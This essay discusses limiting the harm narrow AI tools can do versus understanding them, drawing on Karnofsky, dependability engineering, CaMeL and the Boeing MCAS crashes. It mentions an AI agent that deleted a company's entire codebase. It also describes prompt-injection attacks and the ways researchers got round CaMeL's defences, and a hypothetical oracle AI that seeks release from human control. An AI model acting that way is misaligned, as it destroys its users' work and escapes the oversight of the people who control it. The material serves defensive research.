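# Limiting the damage a narrow AI tool can do versus lowering the chance that it fails

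## What severity, likelihood, narrowness and understanding mean here

Engineers can make an AI tool safer by restricting what it can do, so that a malfunction causes only limited harm, or by learning how it works well enough that an unforeseen malfunction becomes unlikely. One proposal for managing the risks of powerful AI systems combines these approaches by using only narrow tools whose operation people understand well. Such tools might scan software for security holes, screen orders for synthetic DNA, or watch a more capable AI system for signs of misbehaviour.

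Being narrow and being well understood are separate requirements for a tool. Narrowness limits severity, which is how much harm a given failure would cause. Understanding lowers likelihood, which is the probability of a failure per use, per hour or per year.

### From "tool AI" to two separate hopes

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave an early statement of the idea in a 2012 post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. He explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend a research group that expected future superhuman AI to pursue a built-in goal. He objected, among other things, that the group had neglected a safer design, which he called a tool.

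Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. He described the difference between a tool and an agent with two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise a parameter P, given data D. The agent then executes A, while the tool shows the user the calculation, including what A is, which intermediate outcomes it would probably bring about, and which other actions also score well.

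That design contains two protections. The tool executes nothing, so a bad answer does harm only if a person acts on it. The user also sees the reasoning, so a bad answer is easier to catch. Karnofsky treated these as a package, and he granted that a tool might still misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first. But a program can have one protection without the other. It can display its best answer without an intelligible account of how it got there, or it may show all its working and also have the authority to act. Karnofsky had in mind a general intelligence far more capable than any person, so his tool was not narrow in its task, even though it only displayed its output.

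In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled guessing that experts had strong reasons not to worry about advanced AI, and that the tool-agent distinction was a good candidate for one. He had since concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, so he withdrew his guess about the experts. The post does not argue that the distinction itself was a mistake.

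By 2022, in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Karnofsky had separated the two protections into different routes to safety, "digital neuroscience" and "limited AI". He also listed a third, in which AI systems check one another. Digital neuroscience means reading, and perhaps rewriting, an AI system's internal workings, so that people can learn what it aims at without inferring this from its behaviour. Limited AI means leaving certain information out of a system's training, confining it to short-run goals, or giving it only particular abilities. He compared humanity to an eight-year-old who has inherited a company and must hire an adult to run it. The child might be able to read the applicants' minds, or might limit the authority and knowledge of whoever gets the job.

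Digital neuroscience may prove technically too hard. Karnofsky put the odds of reaching even a basic form of it at about 50/50 if transformative AI was less than a decade away. For limited AI, he worried about competition. He expected unlimited systems to become more powerful eventually, so a great deal would depend on whether developers stayed with limited ones long enough. He also suggested using limited systems for protective work, such as patching security holes that dangerous AI systems would otherwise exploit. This is close to the proposal at issue, but he did not require anyone to understand how the limited systems work internally.

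### Failure, fault and risk

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) applies the vocabulary of safety engineering to AI. A failure occurs when a system departs from its specified behaviour, or from behaviour that people reasonably expected but didn't write down. A fault is the defect in design, training or construction that causes the failure. The fault first produces an error, which is an incorrect value or configuration in the system's internal state, and the error leads to the failure. In an autopilot, a wrong sign in one line of code would be a fault, the false altitude in its memory an error, and the unwanted dive a failure. A fault can lie dormant for years if no input triggers it.

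Designers can intervene at several points in this sequence. Fault avoidance removes defects before use and depends heavily on understanding. Fault tolerance detects and corrects errors before they become failures. Failure management makes it more likely that the remaining failures end safely, as when a failed train stops instead of crashing. Restricting a tool's actions is mostly failure management, because it leaves the fault in place but limits what the fault can lead to.

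Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish component failures from system failures, in which every component meets its requirements but the interactions between components cause harm. They classify the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima as system failures or a mix of the two. Someone who understands one tool thoroughly therefore may not know how it will behave in combination with everything around it.

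The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates malfunctions from misuse, where people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm. Likelihood, as defined above, covers only malfunctions. A restricted interface also helps against misuse, because an attacker who takes over a tool can do only what that tool can do.

Risk combines the two quantities:

risk = likelihood × severity

Most tools can fail in several ways, so the total expected harm is R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …, where each p is the likelihood of one kind of failure and each s is the harm that failure does. R is measured per use, per hour or per year, depending on the unit of p.

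Suppose a billing tool makes a $100 mistake once in every 1,000 uses, and a payment tool makes a $100,000 mistake once in every million. Both have an expected loss of ten cents per use. A spending limit of $1,000 on the payment tool would cut that loss a hundredfold, even if nobody knew why the tool fails. The same limit wouldn't help the billing tool, because its mistakes are only $100, so its owner has to find the fault.

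Bloomfield and Rushby describe the usual practice in assurance as treating severity as fixed and limiting risk by establishing a bound on how often failures occur. A severity cap, by contrast, is an enforced upper limit on the harm a system can do through its interface, whatever happens inside it. The cap can be useful even when nobody knows how likely the system is to fail.

The formula rates a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as equal whenever the products match, which is hard to accept when the disaster is permanent. For many new technologies, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend learning from failures and recovering from them, but they note that this strategy does not directly apply where the harm is existential or irreversible.

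A protective tool, which is meant to detect, block or limit harm from another system, can take a wrong action, such as shutting down a healthy machine. It can also fail to stop something it should have stopped, and the severity of that failure depends on what gets through.

### What "narrow" covers

"Narrow" can describe a system's task, its interface or its knowledge. The interface is everything through which a system can affect the world: its actions, outputs, permissions and rate of use. Karnofsky's 2012 tool had an unlimited task and a narrow interface. In 2022 he used "narrow" for systems with limited abilities, such as one that can help with safety research but does not understand human psychology well enough to manipulate anyone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as distinct properties that developers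 can limit. A tool with a narrow task may still have a lot of knowledge that the task does not require. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) describes experiments on a synthetic task in which networks sometimes needed training on a broad range of data to learn a narrow skill, because that skill depended on others. It also reports that skills are often not confined to a separate set of components that engineers could remove. From here on, "narrow" refers to task and interface.

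Narrow tools can still do serious harm. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) studies 177,000 software functions that AI agents can call. It argues that narrow tools with clear risk profiles are easier to govern than general-purpose ones, and gives a cryptocurrency transfer function as an example. But a single call to such a function could empty an account. Knowing exactly what a tool can do makes it possible to set a severity cap, but someone still has to set one to limit the harm.

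### Grades of understanding

"Well understood" can describe several states of knowledge. The weakest is a record of test results. Testers give a system many inputs and count the failures, which helps predict how it will handle similar inputs but doesn't explain its behavior. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that, with no other information, n hours without a failure support only about even odds of another n hours without one.

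Knowing the design goes further. The engineers know what the parts are, what each is for and how they connect. With conventional software, this comes close to knowing how the program produces its behaviour, because people wrote the steps. Knowing a neural network's design doesn't explain its behaviour in the same way, because developers choose the architecture and training procedure, and training then adjusts a vast number of connection strengths by trial and error. In 2022, Karnofsky gave the example of AlphaZero, a chess-playing system. Someone who opens it up to learn why it made a particular move finds only numbers, with no rule about controlling the centre of the board. Such a system is opaque, meaning that people know its behaviour from testing but do not understand its internal workings.

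Mechanistic understanding is knowledge of how a system's internal parts produce its behaviour, good enough to predict that behaviour in untested cases. An account of a network that fits every example already seen but fails on new ones only describes the test results. Digital neuroscience aims for mechanistic understanding, which researchers in 2022 had reached only for parts of AI systems and for very small, simplified systems.

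Proof is the strictest grade, though it may cover only one property. A formal proof can establish that a mathematical model of a system satisfies a stated property for every input the model allows. Bloomfield and Rushby separate validation, which asks whether the requirements would make the system safe in its environment, from verification, which asks whether the finished system meets them. Given assumptions about the environment, proof can settle questions of verification, but it cannot show that the requirements are the right ones. Karnofsky raised this problem in 2012, quoting Wei Dai's comment that security proofs in cryptography often turn out to contain a mistake or use the wrong definition of "secure".

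### Four combinations

Narrowness and understanding vary independently, and each combination has a real example.

| | Understood | Opaque |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Narrow** | Thermostat | AlphaFold |
| **Broad** | seL4 operating-system kernel | Large language model agent |

A mechanical thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the temperature changes and opens or closes a switch. It can only turn the heating on and off. Engineers can list the ways it breaks, such as a switch that sticks or a strip that loses its calibration, and a manufacturer can measure how often each happens by running thousands of units through years' worth of switching. The worst failure in an ordinary house is an overheated room or, if the heating never comes on, frozen pipes and danger to a frail occupant. Severity also depends on what the tool is connected to, so if the same thermostat controlled a vaccine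 freezer, the worst failure would be a spoiled stock of vaccine.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, takes a protein's amino acid sequence and returns a three-dimensional shape with confidence scores. Its worst direct failure is a wrong shape with a high confidence score, which could waste months of a laboratory's work. Such a mistake would have to get through experiments and clinical trials before it could affect a patient. Biologists know a good deal about how often AlphaFold is wrong, because they can compare its predictions with structures that laboratories have measured. They cannot fully trace how the network arrives at a given shape, so they have less reason to trust those error rates for proteins unlike the ones in the comparison.

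seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which memory and hardware. Its task is narrow, but it belongs in the lower row because its permissions are about as broad as a computer allows. In the worst failure, one program could read or overwrite everything else on the machine, with consequences that depend on what the machine controls. The evidence about the likelihood of failure is unusually strong. In 2009 its developers completed a machine-checked proof that its C code matches its specification. The proof rules out whole classes of programming fault as long as its assumptions hold, including the assumption that the hardware behaves as the developers modelled it. It does not give a failure rate, and harm is still possible if an assumption is false or the specification itself permits something harmful.

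A large language model agent is a text-generating model with access to other software, so it can run commands, edit files or send messages. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes how, with this access, a small reasoning error that would once have produced a wrong sentence can now produce a harmful action. According to the Singapore Consensus document, an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025. An agent's permissions determine the worst it can do, and when they are broad, nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Estimates of how likely an agent is to fail come mainly from tests, but *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* warns that good behaviour under one kind of oversight may not carry over to settings with different tools, incentives or monitoring.

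Engineers can change the severity of a tool's failures without changing how well they understand the tool, and vice versa. Removing an agent's permission to delete files makes its worst failure less severe but doesn't improve anyone's understanding of the model. Moving seL4 from a hobbyist's computer to an aircraft makes a failure more severe but doesn't change the strength of the proof.

Narrowness and understanding often go together in practice, because the conditions under which people build narrow tools make them easier to test. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on AI in policing, recommends narrow tools over general-purpose AI wherever a narrow tool can do the job. It attributes much of their safety to three of these conditions: bounded tasks, defined data and measurable outputs. AlphaFold had all three, which gave biologists good statistics on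 its errors, although the network itself stayed opaque.

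## How a restricted interface caps the damage a failing tool can do

The actions available to a tool limit how much damage it can do, and engineers can list those actions without understanding how the tool chooses among them.

### The cap as a formula

Let A be the set of outputs that a tool's interface permits, and let X be the set of situations in which people might use the tool. Write h(a, x) for the harm that follows if the tool produces output a in situation x. The worst that a single use can do is

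s_max = the largest value of h(a, x), over every a in A and every x in X

If the tool acts at most n times, the total harm H satisfies

H ≤ n × s_max

The bound holds because n numbers that are each no greater than s_max cannot add up to more than n × s_max. This doesn't depend on what happens inside the tool, so the bound is the same whether the outputs come from a thermostat, an opaque neural network, or a saboteur who has taken over the controls.

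The cap also bounds the expected harm R from the previous section. If we count each use by its worst failure, the likelihoods of the different failures add up to at most one. Since no failure does more harm than s_max, R cannot exceed s_max per use, however likely failure is. An owner who knows that the tool fails with probability p can tighten this bound to p × s_max. For example, a payment tool that can send at most $1,000 per transfer and make at most 20 transfers a day can lose at most $20,000 a day. If one transfer in 10,000 goes wrong, the expected loss is at most $2 a day. Even a large error in the estimate of p would change only the $2 figure, not the $20,000 limit.

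Engineers can make the permitted set A depend on the situation, so that a train's doors open only when the train is standing still. This lowers s_max without removing a useful output, but something then has to detect the situation correctly. A also has to include doing nothing, because any tool can crash. If doing nothing is the most harmful item in A, as it may be for a protective tool, restricting the tool's other outputs won't lower s_max.

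### What the cap depends on

The arithmetic is beyond dispute, so a cap can only fail because one of its assumptions is false. There are four of them:

- Something enforces the restriction on every route by which the tool can act.
- Engineers know the worst consequence of each permitted output in every situation where it could occur.
- Something limits how often the tool acts, and in how many places at once.
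- People and other systems cannot turn the permitted outputs into larger effects.

Enforcement is the most familiar engineering problem of the four. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) proposes a design for corporate software agents and states three assumptions behind its guarantee. A correctly working checkpoint must stand on every path to an action, the cryptographic keys that prove authorisation must stay secure, and the system must carry out the same action that the checkpoint approved. The paper is conceptual and reports no measurements, but its assumptions apply to almost any enforced limit.

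The formula also implicitly assumes that harms from repeated uses add up, but two outputs that are each harmless may be dangerous together. A value of s_max calculated for isolated uses would then be too low, so the situation x has to include everything the tool has already done.

### An infusion pump with a dose limit

An infusion pump pushes a drug from a syringe into a patient's vein at a programmed rate. Suppose a hospital uses one to give an adult a strong painkiller. (The numbers here are invented.) The syringe holds 60 mg, and the normal rate is 1 mg an hour. A hard limit stops the pump from delivering more than 2 mg in any hour, and a nurse checks the patient every four hours. Doctors know that 8 mg over four hours would leave this patient drowsy but safe, and that more than 10 mg in that time could stop the patient's breathing.

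With the limit, the patient receives at most 4 × 2 = 8 mg before the nurse arrives, whereas a fault could otherwise empty the syringe within minutes. The hospital can rely on this maximum without knowing whether the cause was a misplaced decimal point, corrupted memory or a learned model that adjusts the dose badly. The limit only rules out doses that are too high, so it doesn't help a patient whose pump stops.

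Now break each condition in turn.

Suppose the limit is a line of code in the same program that calculates the rate. If a fault makes the program skip that line, the device could deliver all 60 mg. A motor that physically cannot turn faster than the limit allows would enforce it despite any software fault. The makers of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine left out hardware safeguards of this kind, and software faults led to massive overdoses in several patients.

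The hospital can also be wrong about the consequences even when the limit works perfectly. The pump measures volume, so it enforces a limit of 2 mg an hour by delivering no more than 2 ml an hour of a solution that contains 1 mg per ml. If the pharmacy supplies a solution ten times as strong, the patient can receive 80 mg in four hours without the pump ever exceeding its limit. A total of 8 mg is also safe for this adult but perhaps not for a child.

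If staff connect a second pump to the same patient, the worst case rises to 16 mg. If the nurse misses her rounds, a single pump running at 2 mg an hour can deliver 48 mg in a day. Each hourly dose is harmless by itself, so someone who considered each hour separately would set s_max to zero and wrongly conclude that the pump could run forever. The limit also depends on how an hour is measured. A counter that resets on the hour would allow 2 mg at 1:59 and another 2 mg at 2:01.

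People can also amplify the effect. The pump has a screen that shows how much drug it has delivered. If a fault makes the screen show zero after the pump has delivered 8 mg, a doctor may inject another 8 mg by hand. An engineer who listed only the pump's physical effects would have missed this risk, because the number on the screen is a permitted output and cannot hurt anyone directly.

### Granting only what the job needs

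Computer security has had a general rule for restricting interfaces since 1975, when Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Their principle of least privilege gives every program and every user only the privileges that the job requires. Its main purpose, they wrote, is to limit the damage from an accident or error. They added that if few programs hold a privilege, investigators have few programs to examine when someone misuses it. The paper's principle of complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object, is the same as the enforcement condition.

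Least privilege limits damage by giving a program only the access its task requires. A program that summarises email needs to read the inbox but not send anything. If the operating system withholds the sending function, the program cannot forward the owner's mail to a stranger, even if it has a bug or an attacker has tampered with it.

The principle of least privilege can lower the cap on damage only so far, because a tool must keep the privileges its job requires. Payroll software, for example, must be able to pay people. A general assistant has an open-ended job, so even the smallest set of privileges that covers it may be very large. Designers who want a lower cap have to narrow the job. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by eleven researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft, ETH Zurich and elsewhere on building agents that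 are deliberately unable to solve arbitrary tasks. The researchers present this loss of generality as a trade-off for security.

### A cooling controller inside operators' bounds

Cooling a data centre is a naturally limited task. In 2018 DeepMind described an AI system that directly controlled the cooling equipment in several of Google's data centres. An earlier version had only recommended settings, which human operators could choose whether to apply.

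Every five minutes the system took readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the software picked the best combination that satisfied safety constraints written by the data centre's operators. It sent its choice to the local control system, which checked the instructions against its own constraints before carrying them out. Operators could take back control at any time, and rule-based control took over if the AI system stopped working.

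The operators had to know what each permitted setting would do to the building, and years of experience with pumps, chillers and cooling towers had prepared them well for this. Nobody had to know why the networks preferred one setting to another. A bad choice inside the bounds would mostly waste electricity.

DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30 per cent, up from 12 per cent when the system first took control. The company said it had deliberately kept the system within a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some potential savings. The limit on simultaneous use is probably the condition that needs the most care here. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day at each site, and one faulty update could affect every site that runs it. Bounds that are safe for one building may not be safe for the electricity grid if many buildings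 go to the same extreme at once.

### An oracle that picks from a short list

The effect of an answer to a question is much harder to predict, because it depends on who reads the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an extreme form of this problem in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They use "oracle" to mean an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it gets the most reward by escaping from human control, and that at least one of its possible answers would eventually lead people to release it. If the oracle could give any answer it chose, it would give one that leads to its release.

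A low-bandwidth oracle can only choose its answer from a list that people have checked for answers that could lead to an escape. In the most restricted version, it answers a single question with yes or no, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone to release it.

If the designers want more general answers, they can estimate K, the length of the shortest message that could do harm, and permit only shorter ones. A message of b bits has 2^b possible versions, so five bits give 32 possible answers, which a person can read through in advance, and ten bits give 1,024. A message of only 100 lower-case letters and spaces has about 10^143 possible versions, which is too many to check, and some of them might be persuasive. Shorter messages also leave less room for an argument or a set of instructions. K is still a guess about human psychology, and a wrong guess would break the condition that people know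 the consequences.

A short list can still be useful. One of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples is a list of m companies, from which the oracle has to pick the one whose shares will do best over the next week. At the end of the week, it receives a reward of

R = (m − r) / (m − 1)

where r is the rank of the company it picked. The best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0. If the oracle fails or deceives its users, they lose whatever they staked on the worst company in the list.

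The example also shows that a short answer can have large effects. If investors hear the prediction and buy the shares, the oracle's answer has helped make itself true. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider the design least suited to questions whose answers can make an unlikely outcome likely.

Repeated questions cause the most trouble. Suppose people trust any 5-bit message but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each half would be approved, but nobody has approved the 1,024 combinations, and the two halves together might spell out a harmful message. Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to check and reward each answer before asking for the next one. They also require the reward to be episodic, meaning that the system pursues only the reward for its current answer. This is a requirement on the system's goals, so capping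 a long series of answers takes knowledge of the oracle's internals unless people can check the whole series. Capping a single answer doesn't require that knowledge.

### CaMeL: limiting what untrusted data can trigger

Agents built on large language models are vulnerable to prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and an agent that reads them may follow them as if they came from its user. Developers can train a model to ignore such instructions most of the time, but they cannot yet show that it always will.

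CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, leaves the model as it is and restricts what the data can set in motion. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting. The system uses two language models:

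1. A privileged model sees the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts an address from it, and sends the reminder to that address.
2. A quarantined model reads the email and returns the address. It has no access to tools, so it cannot send anything, whatever the email contains.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It tags every value with its origin and with who may read it, and it checks a policy before each action. The address came from an email, so it is untrusted. If the policy permits sending only to trusted addresses, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user to approve it.

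Willison proposed the division between two models in 2023. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that the division wasn't enough, because an attacker could leave the plan alone and change the address that the quarantined model extracts. The tags and policies are meant to catch this change.

The guarantee has a stronger and a weaker part. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call the stronger part control flow integrity, meaning that the plan alone determines which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions, and the planner never sees untrusted data. An attacker may influence which branch of the plan the system follows but cannot add a new step. The weaker part covers what goes into those steps, and its protection is only as good as the policies, which somebody has to write and maintain.

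### How much usefulness CaMeL costs

Researchers mostly test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 realistic tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, with 629 test cases in which an attacker tries to hijack the agent. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give a completion rate of 67 per cent and blame many of the failures on a strict policy that treats all untrusted data as equally risky. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (30 per cent) but stopped all 629 attacks.

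Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, offer the most direct comparison because they ran CaMeL with its policy checks on and off. CaMeL made three attempts at each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With the checks off, it completed 67 per cent of attempts using one language model and 71 per cent using another. With the checks on, it completed 37.5 per cent with either model. The sample is small, and the margin of error on the 37.5 per cent figure is about 27 percentage points. Garby and colleagues were also testing CaMeL against a system of their own, as were SecureClaw's developers.

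In the same runs, with the policy checks off but planning still separated from reading, the attacker succeeded in only 5 of the 622 attack runs that finished. With the checks on, the attacker succeeded in none of the 588 that finished. So the separation stopped most of the attacks, and the checks stopped the last one per cent or so but also cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half. Whether the checks are worth that loss depends on whether the failures come from random error or from an attacker. Against random error, a reduction from one per cent to zero may not justify the loss. But Willison argues that 99 per cent is a failing grade in security, because an attacker's job is to find the attacks that still get through.

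Newer models have also changed the comparison. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a recent model resisted every attack in a selection of the original AgentDojo cases, with or without a defence. On newly written cases, 17.5 per cent of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent, 7.5 per cent against one using PromptArmor and 2.5 per cent against CaMeL. CaMeL's utility score was only 27.5 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for PromptArmor.

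An attack can count as a success on these benchmarks without breaking CaMeL's guarantee. In one banking task, the user tells the agent to make whatever payment a document specifies, and the attacker alters the document. The agent follows the user's request when it makes the altered payment. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers exclude this case from the threats the system is meant to stop.

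Some of the apparent loss in usefulness may come from how researchers measure it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the loss from such restrictions at up to 30 per cent of task completion on AgentDojo, but they object to the comparison behind that figure. Researchers usually test the restricted agent with no human help and compare it with an unrestricted agent that can take any action without approval. In practice, many companies would make a person approve the unrestricted agent's important actions. When Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals, simple tracking of where data came from reduced the number needed by up to a third, with no loss in completed tasks. Their own agent also takes the security policies into account when it plans. If a trustworthy email lists ten jobs, the agent can ask the user to vouch for the email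 once instead of asking for ten separate approvals.

Limiting the number of approval requests matters for safety as well as convenience. Debenedetti and colleagues warned of user fatigue, and Willison explains that people who are constantly asked for approval may start approving everything. If they do, the policy enforces very little.

### Where CaMeL's cap is weakest

Work on CaMeL since its release has found weaknesses under all four conditions.

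Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL has no mathematical proof of soundness, and they found gaps in how it tracks secret data. For example, the interpreter marks a variable as secret when a step that depends on secret data changes it. If the step doesn't run, the variable keeps its old value and its public label, which can reveal the secret. The loop that retries failed plans is also outside the tracked part of the system. Each retry can leak one bit about whether a policy blocked the previous attempt, and enough retries can leak the whole secret.

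The consequences of an action are harder to know when an agent operates a computer through its screen. A function that sends an email has a clear effect, so someone can write a policy for it. A click at a certain point on the screen might close a window, delete a file or open an attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to this kind of work and found that attackers could not add steps to the plan, but could use fake buttons to steer the agent down a harmful branch that the plan already contained. With this restriction, the system kept up to 57 per cent of a leading model's performance on the best of five attempts, and 28 per cent on a single attempt.

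Repeated actions can get past policies that apply to one action at a time. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) note in *CaMeLoT* that a CaMeL policy has access to the current action, its inputs and their origins, and that CaMeL offers no natural way to state rules about a whole run. A ceiling on the total value of many small payments would be such a rule. Their extension translates the agent's plan into a finite-state model and checks it against rules about the order of events before anything runs. The model simplifies loops conservatively, so the check also rejects some safe plans.

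Permitted outputs can also lead to larger effects once they leave the system. Tallam and Miller observe that CaMeL does not inspect the text that people read. If a summary repeats an attacker's hidden instruction, an employee may follow it, and other AI agents can follow it faster. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected several agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and found that CaMeL's guarantee did not hold for the group. One agent handled text as untrusted data, then passed it on as part of a request, and the next agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user.

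On Peters-Gill and colleagues' benchmark for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent when each agent had its own protection. They then gave the agents separate channels for instructions and data, so that text labelled untrusted keeps that label when it is passed on. This lowered the rate to 0.0 per cent. The agents also completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest for the most capable models.

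## Narrow systems whose failures did great harm, or could

The attacks on CaMeL took place in benchmarks, so no one lost real money. In aviation and finance, systems with missing limits have done real damage, even though their tasks were much narrower than an office assistant's. These cases test the common assumption that a tool with a narrow task can do only limited harm.

Two of the best-documented cases involve an aircraft control function and a router for share orders, neither of which used machine learning. Engineers had written the rules and could read the code, so the harm did not come from an opaque model.

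### MCAS: a small movement that could repeat

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than the previous 737 had. In tests, the new engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing's remedy included a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS could only move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down and later let it back up.

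The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes when MCAS acted. If a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor reported an angle of attack above a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser. It moved the stabiliser back once the reading fell. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

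Late in the 737 MAX's development, Boeing increased how far the flight-control function MCAS could move the stabiliser, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure recounts in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In the original design, one activation could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed, in conditions that airline flights don't normally meet. Test pilots then found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016, a year before the aircraft's certification, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds. It also raised the maximum movement per activation to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original limit, though MCAS still moved only the stabiliser.

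On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS responded to the false reading by pushing the nose down. The crew corrected this, and MCAS did it again. The crew then flew for almost two minutes with the flaps extended, which keeps MCAS from operating. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push, but the last few only partly, and all 189 people on board died.

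On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the right. After two nose-down movements, the crew apparently cut power to the stabiliser motor, which is the standard remedy. The aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. Flight data suggest the power was back on about half a minute before impact. The crew made two brief corrections, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

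### How the movements added up

A crew could recover from one MCAS activation, but repeated activations were dangerous. According to the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, each command moved the stabiliser by a set amount, regardless of its current position. When the pilots released the trim switch after even a brief correction, MCAS reset and could activate again.

Suppose each activation moves the stabiliser by a degrees and the crew takes back c degrees before releasing the switch. After k rounds, the stabiliser is out of position by

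k × (a − c)

With a = 2.5 and an invented value of c = 2, the error grows by half a degree a round and reaches 5 degrees after ten rounds. If the crew reverses the full 2.5 degrees every time, the error stays at zero, as it roughly did for much of the Lion Air flight. But a few weak corrections in a row are enough to put the aircraft badly out of trim. The FAA found that several commands could leave the stabiliser so far out of position that pilots could not counter it with the elevator, the movable surface they control with the column.

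In the formula H ≤ n × s_max, Boeing had limited the size of each action but not n, the number of actions. Studying single activations could not have made the bound safe either, because 20 activations did much more than 20 times the harm of one.

On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same sensor error. They cut power to the stabiliser motor, trimmed the aircraft by hand and landed safely. So a good response could prevent a disaster, but a limit on the damage a system can do has to work even when people respond badly.

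### A hazard rating that assumed a quick response

Aircraft makers classify each hazard as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the class determines how much protection the design needs. Boeing classed unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The "major" class covers remote events that might increase the crew's workload or reduce their control of the aircraft.

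The NTSB traced the rating to Boeing's assumptions that a crew would readily notice the stabiliser moving, correct it at once and follow the memorised procedure if it kept moving. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its aircraft. To check the rating, it put pilots in a simulator and moved the stabiliser as MCAS would.

The simulation left out the false sensor reading that would cause the movement in practice. On both accident flights, the false reading also set off the captain's stall warning, which shakes the control column, and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to find the stabiliser problem among these alarms. When Boeing redesigned MCAS in 2016, it had pilots re-evaluate the hazard in a simulator and left the rating unchanged.

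The House committee's staff found Boeing records of a November 2012 simulator test in which a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". A Boeing document put the typical reaction time at about four seconds. Boeing recorded the slow result repeatedly between 2015 and 2018 but never reported it to the FAA. In June 2016, one engineer asked whether repeated activations were a safety issue. A colleague thought they were not, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could gradually end up with the stabiliser far out of position.

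Boeing and its critics disagree about how much the FAA knew. An international review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans to describe the low-speed expansion. Boeing told the committee that it had repeatedly informed the FAA of the expansion, and that FAA staff had watched the new version operate in flight tests. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote its report, which is harsher in tone than the NTSB's. But the staff relied on Boeing documents for their account of the slow reaction, and the NTSB independently criticised the assumptions about pilots.

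The rating also shows how a severity estimate can be too low even when engineers know exactly what a function does. Boeing rated the harm for a crew that responded as expected, but s_max is the largest harm over all situations, so it has to include a slow or confused crew. A test pilot had already demonstrated the difference, so seeing it didn't require a deeper understanding of the software.

### The limits that were missing

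Boeing had already built a more restricted version of MCAS for the KC-46, a military refuelling aircraft. The table compares that version with the 737 MAX's, before and after Boeing changed it in response to the crashes. The details come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure and the FAA.

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX at the time of the crashes | 737 MAX after the changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
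| Angle-of-attack sensors | At least two | One | Both |
| Repetition | One movement per activation | Another movement five seconds after a correction, while the reading stayed high | One activation per high-angle event |
| Size of movement | Limited power to push the nose down | Up to 2.5 degrees each time, whatever the stabiliser's position | Stops while the elevator can still control the aircraft's pitch |

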